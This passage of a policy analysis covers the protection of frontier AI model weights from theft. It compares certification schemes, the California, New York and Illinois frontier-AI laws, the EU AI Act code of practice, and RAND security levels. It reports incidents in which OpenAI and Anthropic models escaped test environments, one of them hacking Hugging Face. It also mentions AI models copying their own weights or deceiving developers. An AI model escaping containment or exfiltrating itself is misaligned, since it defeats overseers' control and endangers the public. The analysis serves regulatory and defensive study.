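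The harm from model theft also falls mostly on people other than the buyer. Morgner and colleagues cite the 2016 Mirai attacks, in which hackers used thousands of poorly protected devices in Latin America to attack internet services in the United States. They ask why a Latin American shopper would pay extra to protect American businesses. A company that buys AI services could likewise ask why it should pay extra to prevent crimes committed with a stolen model. In the experiments, people were willing to pay to protect themselves, which is weak evidence that they would pay to protect strangers.

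If customers did care, a label wouldn't have to change many of their decisions. In the earlier invented example, the best protection for society left the company about $209 million worse off. If the company sold $50 billion of AI services a year and kept 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it would recover that loss with about $1 billion of extra sales, an increase of 2%. Customers do have some interest in the security of a developer's network, since a hacker who can reach the weights may also be able to reach their data. But some protections for the weights, such as strict limits on which researchers can read them, do little for customers' privacy.

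Another difficulty is that an assessment of an AI developer's network goes out of date much faster than an assessment of a device. Singapore's label lasts three years, which may suit a router whose design hardly changes, but an AI developer trains new models, rents new computing power and hires new staff all the time.

The risk from insiders is the hardest to assess. Six of the 35 flaws in the payment-card study concerned how the shop stored passwords and card numbers, and no remote scan could have found them. A developer's exposure to its own staff cannot be assessed from outside either. An assessor would have to read access logs, interview employees and perhaps try to copy a file using an ordinary researcher's account. A one-off test could show how much damage a disloyal employee could do, but not whether the company has any disloyal employees.

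### Certificates for the developer itself

The best defence of certification is that it can cover a supplier's own network and serve large customers, not just cover products and serve shoppers. A bank, a cloud company or a government can ask its AI supplier for such a certificate. These customers can afford experts and can read a confidential report that would be dangerous to publish. They may also buy enough to give the supplier a reason to agree.

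This already happens elsewhere. Banks require websites that take card payments to prove that they meet the industry's standard, though the scanner study showed mixed results. Singapore certifies whole organisations under a scheme called the Cyber Trust Mark, which is unrelated to the American label of that name. Owners of critical infrastructure and their auditors now face deadlines to reach the scheme's highest tier for their less critical systems, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore to mandate higher cybersecurity standards for residential routers by 2027* (2026). Singapore also plans to help infrastructure owners by giving them selected classified intelligence about threats and its own detection systems, as Rajah & Tann Asia reports.

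The UK code could encourage the same thing for AI. Under the code, an organisation that uses an outside AI provider is expected to investigate the provider first and "should ensure" that the provider follows the code. If large customers did this, a developer that ignored the code would lose business even though no law required it to comply.

Private customers would still mostly ask about their own risks, such as data leaks or service interruptions. A government has a better reason to ask about the theft of weights, because it is responsible for the people a stolen model could harm. It could require its contractors to hold a suitable certificate, though a developer with plenty of other customers might decide the contracts weren't worth the trouble.

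The choice of certificate would then matter a great deal, because a company can have its management system certified for only part of its business. A certificate for the service that customers use might not cover the cluster where researchers train the next model. Morgner and colleagues warn of a similar problem with products, where buyers assume that the whole device is certified when only some components are.

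To be useful against theft, a certificate would have to cover every system that holds the weights, including rented ones. It would also have to specify the classes of attacker, including insiders, that the defences should stop, and be based on repeated break-in attempts by testers the developer didn't choose. ISO 27001, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 don't require this, so a government that wanted such a certificate would have to commission one.

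## American laws that require disclosure

Codes and certificates are voluntary, but three American states now have laws that bind frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state.

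The company still decides what goes into the framework. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under these laws, the state can fine a company for publishing nothing, making false statements or breaking its own rules, but not just for having weak security.

This is still a real change from the voluntary frameworks. If a company wrote that two people must approve every copy of its model weights, and then let engineers copy them alone, it used to lose only some goodwill if anybody found out. Now it can also be fined. But the company can avoid the fine just as well by never promising the two approvals. Because the law punishes only broken promises, cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

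### The three statutes side by side

The table is based on the texts of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as in California |
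| Duty on weights | Describe how the company "approaches" securing unreleased weights, and follow the framework | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" this, and follow the framework | The same as in California |
| Are insiders named? | Yes, as "internal" parties | Yes, in the same words | Yes, in the same words |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe that one occurred |
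| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None in the Act | Yes, for the same kind of staff |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as in New York |
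| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The Illinois law takes effect in stages. Its clause on model weights applies from 1 January 2028 and lets the company choose the safeguards. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes the law as requiring safeguards against theft from 1 January 2027, which is a year too early.

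The revenue threshold also leaves a gap. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a model worth stealing and would not have to publish anything about how it protects the model. It would have to report critical incidents, but the fines for not reporting apply only to large developers.

### What the clause on weights leaves open

The central clause is nearly identical in the three laws. A company's framework must cover its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", which includes insiders as well as hackers.

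But a company can describe its approach to insiders without promising to stop them. Anthropic's 2025 security standard excluded theft by employees with regular access to systems that process the weights. A framework with the same exclusion would still describe the company's approach to internal parties, and the Californian clause does not clearly forbid it. New York's attorney general might have a better case against a framework that covers insiders in one sentence, because New York requires frameworks to go into detail.

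The laws also define "deploy" but not "unreleased", so they are as unclear as the White House pledges about models already on sale.

The laws also do not specify which attackers a company should withstand. A framework is supposed to manage "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition does not cover a foreign intelligence service that steals a model and closely directs its hacking. A company that designs its security around the definition may therefore underrate one of the more likely reasons a state would steal its weights.

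### An employee copies the weights

Suppose that on 1 March 2028, when the main duties in all three states will apply, an employee of a large developer copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model to a personal cloud account. The company finds out on 11 March. As far as anyone knows, the employee hasn't passed the file on and nobody has been hurt.

The company doesn't have to report this theft to any of the three states. Under each law, theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents, so it doesn't require a report either.

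If the file spreads and the company learns on 1 June that somebody has used it to injure a person, the company then has to report the theft, nearly three months after discovering it.

| Law | Report due if nobody is hurt | Report due if the company learns of an injury on 1 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | None | To the Office of Emergency Services by 16 June |
| RAISE Act, as amended | None | To the office in the Department of Financial Services by 4 June |
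| Illinois Act | None | To the emergency management agency and the attorney general by 4 June |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | To the attorney general and the homeland security division by 14 March, if the theft clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm | Already due in March |

The injury requirement defeats much of the purpose of reporting. In March, the authorities could still have traced the file, warned other developers or checked whether a foreign service had recruited the employee, but by June the file could be anywhere. An intelligence service that keeps the model to itself may never cause an injury that anyone can connect to the theft, so the company might never have to report the kind of theft that worries governments most.

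The company might have had to report the theft if an AI agent had copied the weights on its own. Harm from a catastrophic risk is reportable even if no one is injured, the definition of such a risk includes theft by an unsupervised model, and property can be intangible. A state could therefore argue that the company had lost more than $1 billion in property, an argument it could not make if the thief were human. The company would reply that it still has the original file.

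The company could still face a fine in March for breaking its own framework. If it had promised there that no one person could copy the weights, an attorney general could seek up to $1 million in any of the three states, or up to $3 million in New York and Illinois if the company had broken the law before. If it had promised only "appropriate access controls", it would argue that it had kept its promise and that the theft was bad luck. Taking ten days to notice the theft isn't an offence either, unless the company had promised in its framework to detect one faster.

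Lying about the theft would be riskier than staying silent. If the company announced in April that its controls had worked as described, all three states could fine it for a materially false or misleading statement, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. New York also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as an effort to soften liability. The defense should matter little here, because blaming the thief doesn't explain why the company ignored its own rule.

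None of these laws punishes the employee, who would face the same kind of trade-secret charges as Linwei Ding.

### What New York gave up

New York's lawmakers had already written a better reporting rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version they passed in June 2025, covered the theft, accidental release or "escape" of a model's weights, and unauthorized access to them. An incident was reportable even if nobody was hurt, as long as it provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a model able to help with biological weapons arguably would.

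That version also required more protection. A developer's written protocol had to describe reasonable defences against unauthorized access, "including by sophisticated actors", and the developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a model. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could ask a court to order changes. "Reasonable" and "appropriate" are vague, but a court could at least have judged whether a developer's security was good enough.

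Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. The amended act closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that the amendments also replaced a test for coverage based on computing with one based on revenue. The old test covered any developer that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, even a start-up without customers.

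New York kept a provision that California lacks, for a new office that can write rules, including further reporting requirements, and charge large developers for its running costs. The office could plausibly use its rulemaking power to make companies report thefts before anyone gets hurt. It probably couldn't set a minimum level of security, because the power covers only carrying out the Act and adding disclosures.

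### Auditors and whistleblowers

A state that doesn't inspect companies needs another way to learn when they break their frameworks. Published frameworks help only a little, since a company may black out parts to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. The company must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework section. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted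 copy.

This is much better than the auditing promised in the White House accord, which has no such rules on independence. An auditor in the worked case could compare the promise of two approvals with the access logs and find that one person had copied the file. However, the audit of weight security is only as demanding as the framework. The auditor needs access to experts in frontier model safety, but not necessarily in computer security, and doesn't have to try to break in. The company also picks the auditor, and even the attorney general receives a redacted report.

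Employees may notice a problem much sooner than a yearly auditor. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing certain staff for telling the authorities that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In California, if an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

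These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who guards the weights has a good claim to coverage, especially in California, where the whistleblower chapter covers thefts that damage property as well as those that injure people. A researcher who notices that half the company can copy the weights probably isn't covered, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped audits and whistleblower protection from its final text.

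If a company's framework contains no specific promises, the auditor has little to compare with the company's practice, and an employee worried about poor security can't easily say which rule the company broke.

### The record under SB 53

Only California's law has been in force long enough to have any record. OpenAI wrote its governance framework, which describes controls on unreleased weights fairly concretely, partly in response to that law. The governance framework is separate from OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, so a court might have to decide whether a promise made only in the older document counts as part of the framework that California can enforce.

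Incident reports are confidential. California's first yearly summary, with anonymized and combined figures, is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A theft that injured nobody doesn't have to appear in any of them, so a summary that listed no stolen weights would be almost no evidence that none had been stolen.

The most prominent state action so far over a frontier developer's security relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state is suing under public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI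 over Hugging Face hack*. It also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that the company has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards.

The case concerns escaped agents, not stolen weights, and the court has yet to test the allegations. But it shows why an attorney general might prefer general law to SB 53. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework. The fines in the lawsuit are smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue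 hacking incident* (2026), though there could be many violations. More importantly, the state is arguing that the safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what the company had promised.

California could try the same argument against a company that let criminals steal a dangerous model. It would probably have more trouble if the theft had not yet harmed anyone, and it would first have to know about the theft. The state had to send OpenAI an investigative subpoena in September and complains that the company still hasn't answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53 may not have required a report of the Hugging Face attack, since a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The clause on models that deceive their developer might have covered the attack, but only if the deception materially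 increased a catastrophic risk.

### The federal attempt to displace state laws

Congress can override state laws (pre-emption). In November 2025, members considered adding a pre-emption provision to the annual defence bill. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) records that a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose it. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

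On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. Under the order, some states could also lose federal broadband money. It also called for draft legislation to set a national policy. But a president can't override a state law by executive order alone. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

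Despite the order, Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted its law the following July. Illinois governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). As of December 2026, bills for a national standard are still pending, and developers have to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on 1 January.

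The state laws leave room for a federal rule. California and New York may let developers follow a federal system for reporting incidents if it is at least roughly as strict. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole Act if the rule includes equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. These conditions don't mention protection of weights, so a developer might be able to avoid the Illinois clause on weights by following a federal rule that has no such clause, though the state could object that the rule wasn't equivalent.

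### One light rule or a real minimum

Supporters of pre-emption say that companies need one national rule instead of fifty. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes an emerging common model, which seems more accurate for the rules that affect weights. A company could write one detailed framework for all three states, report every critical incident within 72 hours and hire the auditor Illinois requires. The extra forms and fees are a minor burden for a company with over $500 million in revenue, though they could become a serious one if forty more states each added their own requirements.

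The low burden is also an argument for these laws. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and found that not all large developers were voluntarily publishing enough. A short disclosure requirement is easier to pass than a technical standard and won't go out of date when attackers find new methods. It also gives employees, customers and investors a document they can hold the company to.

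Critics reply that the laws set no minimum level of security. A developer could publish an honest plan to stop ordinary criminals, follow it perfectly and still lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service without breaking any of the three laws. The fines don't make up for this, since $1 million hardly changes what a large company will spend on protection. Repeated violations could cost more, but the statutes don't settle whether a hundred unapproved copies of the weights would count as one violation or a hundred.

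The critics have the better argument about capable thieves. The strongest reply is that disclosure could lead to stricter rules by showing lawmakers what security measures companies use and how often they fail. That would only work if companies reported thefts of weights, which these laws mostly don't require.

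## The European Union's binding duty and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires frontier developers to protect their models, whether or not they have pledged to. According to the text on activeMind.legal, half a sentence in Article 55 requires the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

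Systemic risk means, roughly, that a model is advanced enough to do serious damage to public health, safety or security across the EU. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, poses this risk. It sets no minimum revenue, so start-ups with few sales have to comply too.

"Adequate" is about as vague as "reasonable" or "proportionate", but the same article clarifies it a little by requiring providers to reduce risks to the public. A company would therefore struggle to argue that its security is adequate just because it protects the company from its own losses.

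Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, until a harmonised European standard exists. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter is much more specific than the Act.

### Which attackers a company must plan for

Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop, according to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects.

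The chapter's glossary defines the outside attackers as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have serious hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Apart from the currency, these are RAND's figures for SL3. The glossary's definition of insiders includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, planted spies, AI models that copy their own weights, and accidental leaks.

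So the minimum is roughly SL3, though the chapter doesn't use the term. An early METR template for company frameworks did use it, calling for security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". The summary of the METR (2025) template, written after the final code, refers only to protection against "threat actors".

The code does not explicitly require protection against foreign intelligence services. A company has to defend against them only if it expects them to attack. The maker of one of the world's best models ought to expect this, given RAND's estimate of how many operations leading states can run. But each company makes that judgment itself, so one that planned only for criminals and insiders could say it had followed the code.

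The code is stricter about insiders than some companies' own policies are. Anthropic's 2025 security standard left out employees with access to systems that process the weights, who are the people the European definition describes. Anthropic has signed the code, so the security goal it gives the EU should be broader than that standard was. OpenAI, which has also signed, names no class of attacker in its public governance framework but would have to do so in its confidential reports.

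A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. Many models could also lose this protection within months, as downloadable models catch up. The chapter doesn't explain how to compare two models with different strengths, such as when one is worse at most tasks but better at biology.

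### What the chapter lists

The measures come in pairs, an objective and a way of achieving it. These are the ones that bear most directly on weights and insiders:

| Objective | Listed measure | What the company still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account for every copy | A secure register of all devices and places that store the weights | Little |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls, with an alert if somebody copies the weights to such a device | Who responds to an alert, and how fast |
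| Protect weights in storage and transit | Strong encryption, with the keys on a dedicated security chip | Where encryption is "appropriate" |
| Protect weights in use | Hardware that shields data while a chip is processing it | Whether this is "appropriate" |
| Prevent unnecessary access | Only the people and software that need access get it, with a check at least every six months | Who needs access |
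| Keep intruders away from the machines | Entry for required staff only, and regular searches for unauthorised people and devices | How often to search |
| Keep out hostile recruits | Background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably get access to the weights | How deep the checks go |
| Make staff aware of insider threats | Training in how to recognise and report them | The content of the training |
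| Stop a model from copying itself out | Isolated environments for running models | How strong the isolation is |

This is the most detailed list in any of the instruments so far. The register addresses the risk of forgotten backup copies. Background checks are probably less useful than they sound, since they are aimed at people trying to join a company. Linwei Ding, for example, had been at Google for about three years before he started copying its files. An alert about copying would have been more likely to catch him.

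The chapter also covers models already on sale more clearly than the White House pledges and the American state laws do. After signatories start selling access to a model, they must keep up their security measures until the weights are available for public download or the company has securely deleted them.

### When a company may do something else

A signatory may replace any listed measure with one that achieves the same objective, for example because its computer systems work differently. It has to justify the replacement to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

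This flexibility makes sense because a company that keeps its weights on custom chips may not be able to use a measure designed for ordinary servers. The objectives are also demanding when read literally, since a company could install a particular tool and still fall short of "prevention of unauthorised access".

It is hard to decide whether an alternative, or an "appropriate" measure, is good enough. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for reducing the risk, and allows companies to meet that standard through "best practices", which it defines as what the providers of these advanced models accept as best. If all the leading developers let hundreds of employees read the weights, each could cite the others to defend its own practice. The chapter's opening recitals are more demanding. In them, signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt the state of the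 art, which by definition goes beyond accepted practice. A regulator with strong technical staff could rely heavily on that recital to demand stronger security.

A company also sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. It must explain them, include a safety margin and stop if the risk is too high, but two companies could still set quite different limits for the same danger.

### Testing the defences

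Signatories must make sure that their security works. The listed methods include frequent red-teaming (break-in attempts by testers imitating attackers), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, software that detects intruders, and a team to respond to alerts. "Periodic personnel integrity testing" is meant to show whether the measures against insiders work. This is a rare attempt to test the human side of security, but the chapter doesn't describe what the tests involve.

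The code requires independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a frontier developer with a large security team can be expected to consider its expertise adequate. When testing what a model can do, however, a company must bring in qualified outsiders unless it can't find any or the model is similar to one already judged safe. Outsiders therefore have a much firmer role in checking whether a model could help build a weapon than in checking whether somebody could steal it.

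Red-teaming has no pass mark either. A company could hire testers for two weeks, fix only the route they used to steal its weights, and count the exercise as complete. It would have to describe its defences to the AI Office and attach any outside security reviews as far as confidentiality allows, but it would not have to repeat the test until the testers failed.

### What the AI Office learns

A signatory sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. The report must describe the Security Goal, all the security measures and how they meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's study. The signatory may redact only what national security law requires. This is a big improvement on Illinois, where even the attorney general gets a redacted audit report.

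The timing is less good, because the weights may exist for months before the model is sold, and the detailed account of the defences can arrive after the weeks when a theft would be most valuable to a spy. The AI Office does get some earlier warning. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and must hand over its general framework before launch.

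The incident rule is better than its American counterparts. In the hypothetical case described earlier, a company discovers on 11 March 2028 that an employee has copied its weights. None of the three American states requires a report unless somebody is hurt. A signatory of the European code would have to report the theft to the AI Office by 16 March, because the code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including the exfiltration of weights.

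The five-day deadline applies when the model's "involvement" led to the breach. This probably includes theft, because the glossary's definition of exfiltration covers transfers by any "unauthorised actor", though a company could argue that a stolen model did nothing. A more serious limit is that the five days begin only when the company notices the breach.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers theft, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

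Meta refused to sign the code and still hadn't signed when the EU's enforcement powers were about to begin, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Its refusal doesn't release it from Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that hasn't signed must demonstrate compliance by other means.

A company that doesn't sign the code gives up some convenience. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, and that observers expected them to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. In return, a company outside the code can argue for its own idea of "adequate". It probably couldn't go far below the chapter, because the Commission would have an obvious standard to compare it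 with. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

### Powers, fines and staff

Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish violations. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). This extension matters little for theft, because few models that old are still worth stealing.

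A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, or AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual abuse material. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, so the duty to protect those models and the date enforcement starts did not change.

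The fines are large enough to affect a company's decision to comply. In the earlier invented example, the protection that would be best for society left a company $209 million worse off. If that company sold $50 billion of AI services a year, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, and complying would save it money once the chance of that fine exceeded about 14%. A single fine under SB 53 would be too small to make complying worthwhile, even if it were certain. In the other example, protection against a state service cost the company $1.1 billion more than it saved, so the chance of the maximum fine would have to exceed 73%.

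Those chances depend on what officials can see. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes powers to question staff and inspect premises, but only in investigations of AI systems, meaning products built on a model. For the models themselves, it describes powers to demand documents and evaluate the model. An evaluation shows what a model can do, but not how many people can copy it.

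According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted 100 in that unit. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission sent its questions on security to about ten companies, so the unit has roughly four staff for each company. The unit also has to deal with biological weapons, manipulation and AI systems that escape control.

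People inside the companies could make up for some of this. The AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool for anyone professionally connected to a provider, including engineers and contractors, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The tool is open to many employees whom California's AI law doesn't protect as whistleblowers.

### The first four months of enforcement

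The AI Office sent its first formal requests, which covered theft among other subjects, on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop humans or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can ask again and then fine it. No American state has publicly asked all the leading developers that question.

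After that, attention shifted to escaped AI agents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would severely punish a company with weak security, but it couldn't bring back a stolen copy of the model.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models broke out of test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing. This is also a bad sign for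 detecting theft, which is even harder to notice.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it was still assessing their replies in early December, and it had not fined anyone.

The cases could still clarify whether the Act covers the weights of an unfinished model. The Act contains exemptions for research, and a company might argue that a model it hasn't yet sold falls under them. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts accept it, companies would find that argument harder to make. The code already covers development before launch, but it is voluntary.

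### How light the rule still is

Penalties under the European rule are no longer light, but day-to-day supervision remains fairly light, because a company writes its own Security Goal above the minimum and no outsider routinely tries to breach its defences. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice". It uses its formal powers when talks aren't enough.

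Talks may well be the better way to start. Officials and security engineers can fix a weakness in a week, while a formal case might take years, and companies tend to be more open with a regulator that isn't preparing to fine them. But talks rely on what the company knows and chooses to mention, so a company that overestimates its own security will unintentionally mislead the regulator.

Pressure from Washington could also weaken enforcement. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Most of the companies with weights worth stealing are American. If they expect the Commission to avoid another dispute like this, the 3% fine will influence their security budgets much less than its size suggests.

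## What it takes to keep out a determined attacker or insider

The European code's minimum is roughly SL3, so a company can follow the code in full and still lose its model to a foreign intelligence service. Keeping such a service out would take different chips and buildings, stricter working habits and some help from the state.

RAND's 2024 study is still the best starting catalogue of ways to steal model weights. It lists 38, in nine categories that range from running unauthorised code and using stolen logins to bribing staff and breaking into the building. The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed much more about spies, suppliers and physical access, so the advice on stopping the most capable attackers is the least certain.

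Mitch and colleagues counted 126 protective measures that the study lists for SL2 to SL4 alone. They compared these with five existing sets of security standards and guidance and found no detailed standard for several of the measures, including limits on outgoing data and monitoring of how staff use the weights. An auditor checking one of these measures would have to decide what counts as doing it well.

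### From a catalogue to a standard

Several groups have since tried to fill these gaps. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed the gaps, covering threats from foreign states and sophisticated insiders.

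In July the American standards agency, NIST, published a first draft of its own, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). It proposes basic security recommendations, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). More may follow, since a NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a government framework for AI data centres.

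The most ambitious attempt is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group brings together AI developers, chip makers, data-centre operators and national security specialists, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sets out the measures a company must start preparing years in advance. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though this doesn't mean their employers endorse or meet it.

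### The main protections

This table combines RAND's levels with the SL5 draft. The third column gives the level at which RAND first lists a serious version of each measure.

| Measure | Whom it mainly stops | Level | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer copies of the weights | Intruders who find a forgotten backup | SL2 | Somebody steals a copy the company still needs |
| Narrow access | Insiders, and hackers with a stolen login | SL3 | The few people with access turn or make a mistake |
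| Approval by two people | A lone insider | SL3 | Both collude, or one approves everything |
| Hardened interfaces | Users of the model who want the file | SL3 | The interface has a flaw |
| Encryption while the model runs | A hacker or administrator who controls the computer around the chip | SL4 | Somebody attacks the chip physically |
| Hardware limits on outgoing data | Remote thieves, even undetected ones | SL4 | Somebody carries out a drive |
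| Fully isolated networks | Remote hackers | SL5 | An insider or an infected component gets inside |
| Supply-chain checks | Spies who tamper with software or equipment before delivery | SL3 | The tampering is too subtle to find |
| Staff vetting and monitoring | Planted, bribed, coerced or careless employees | SL3 | A person with a clean record changes |
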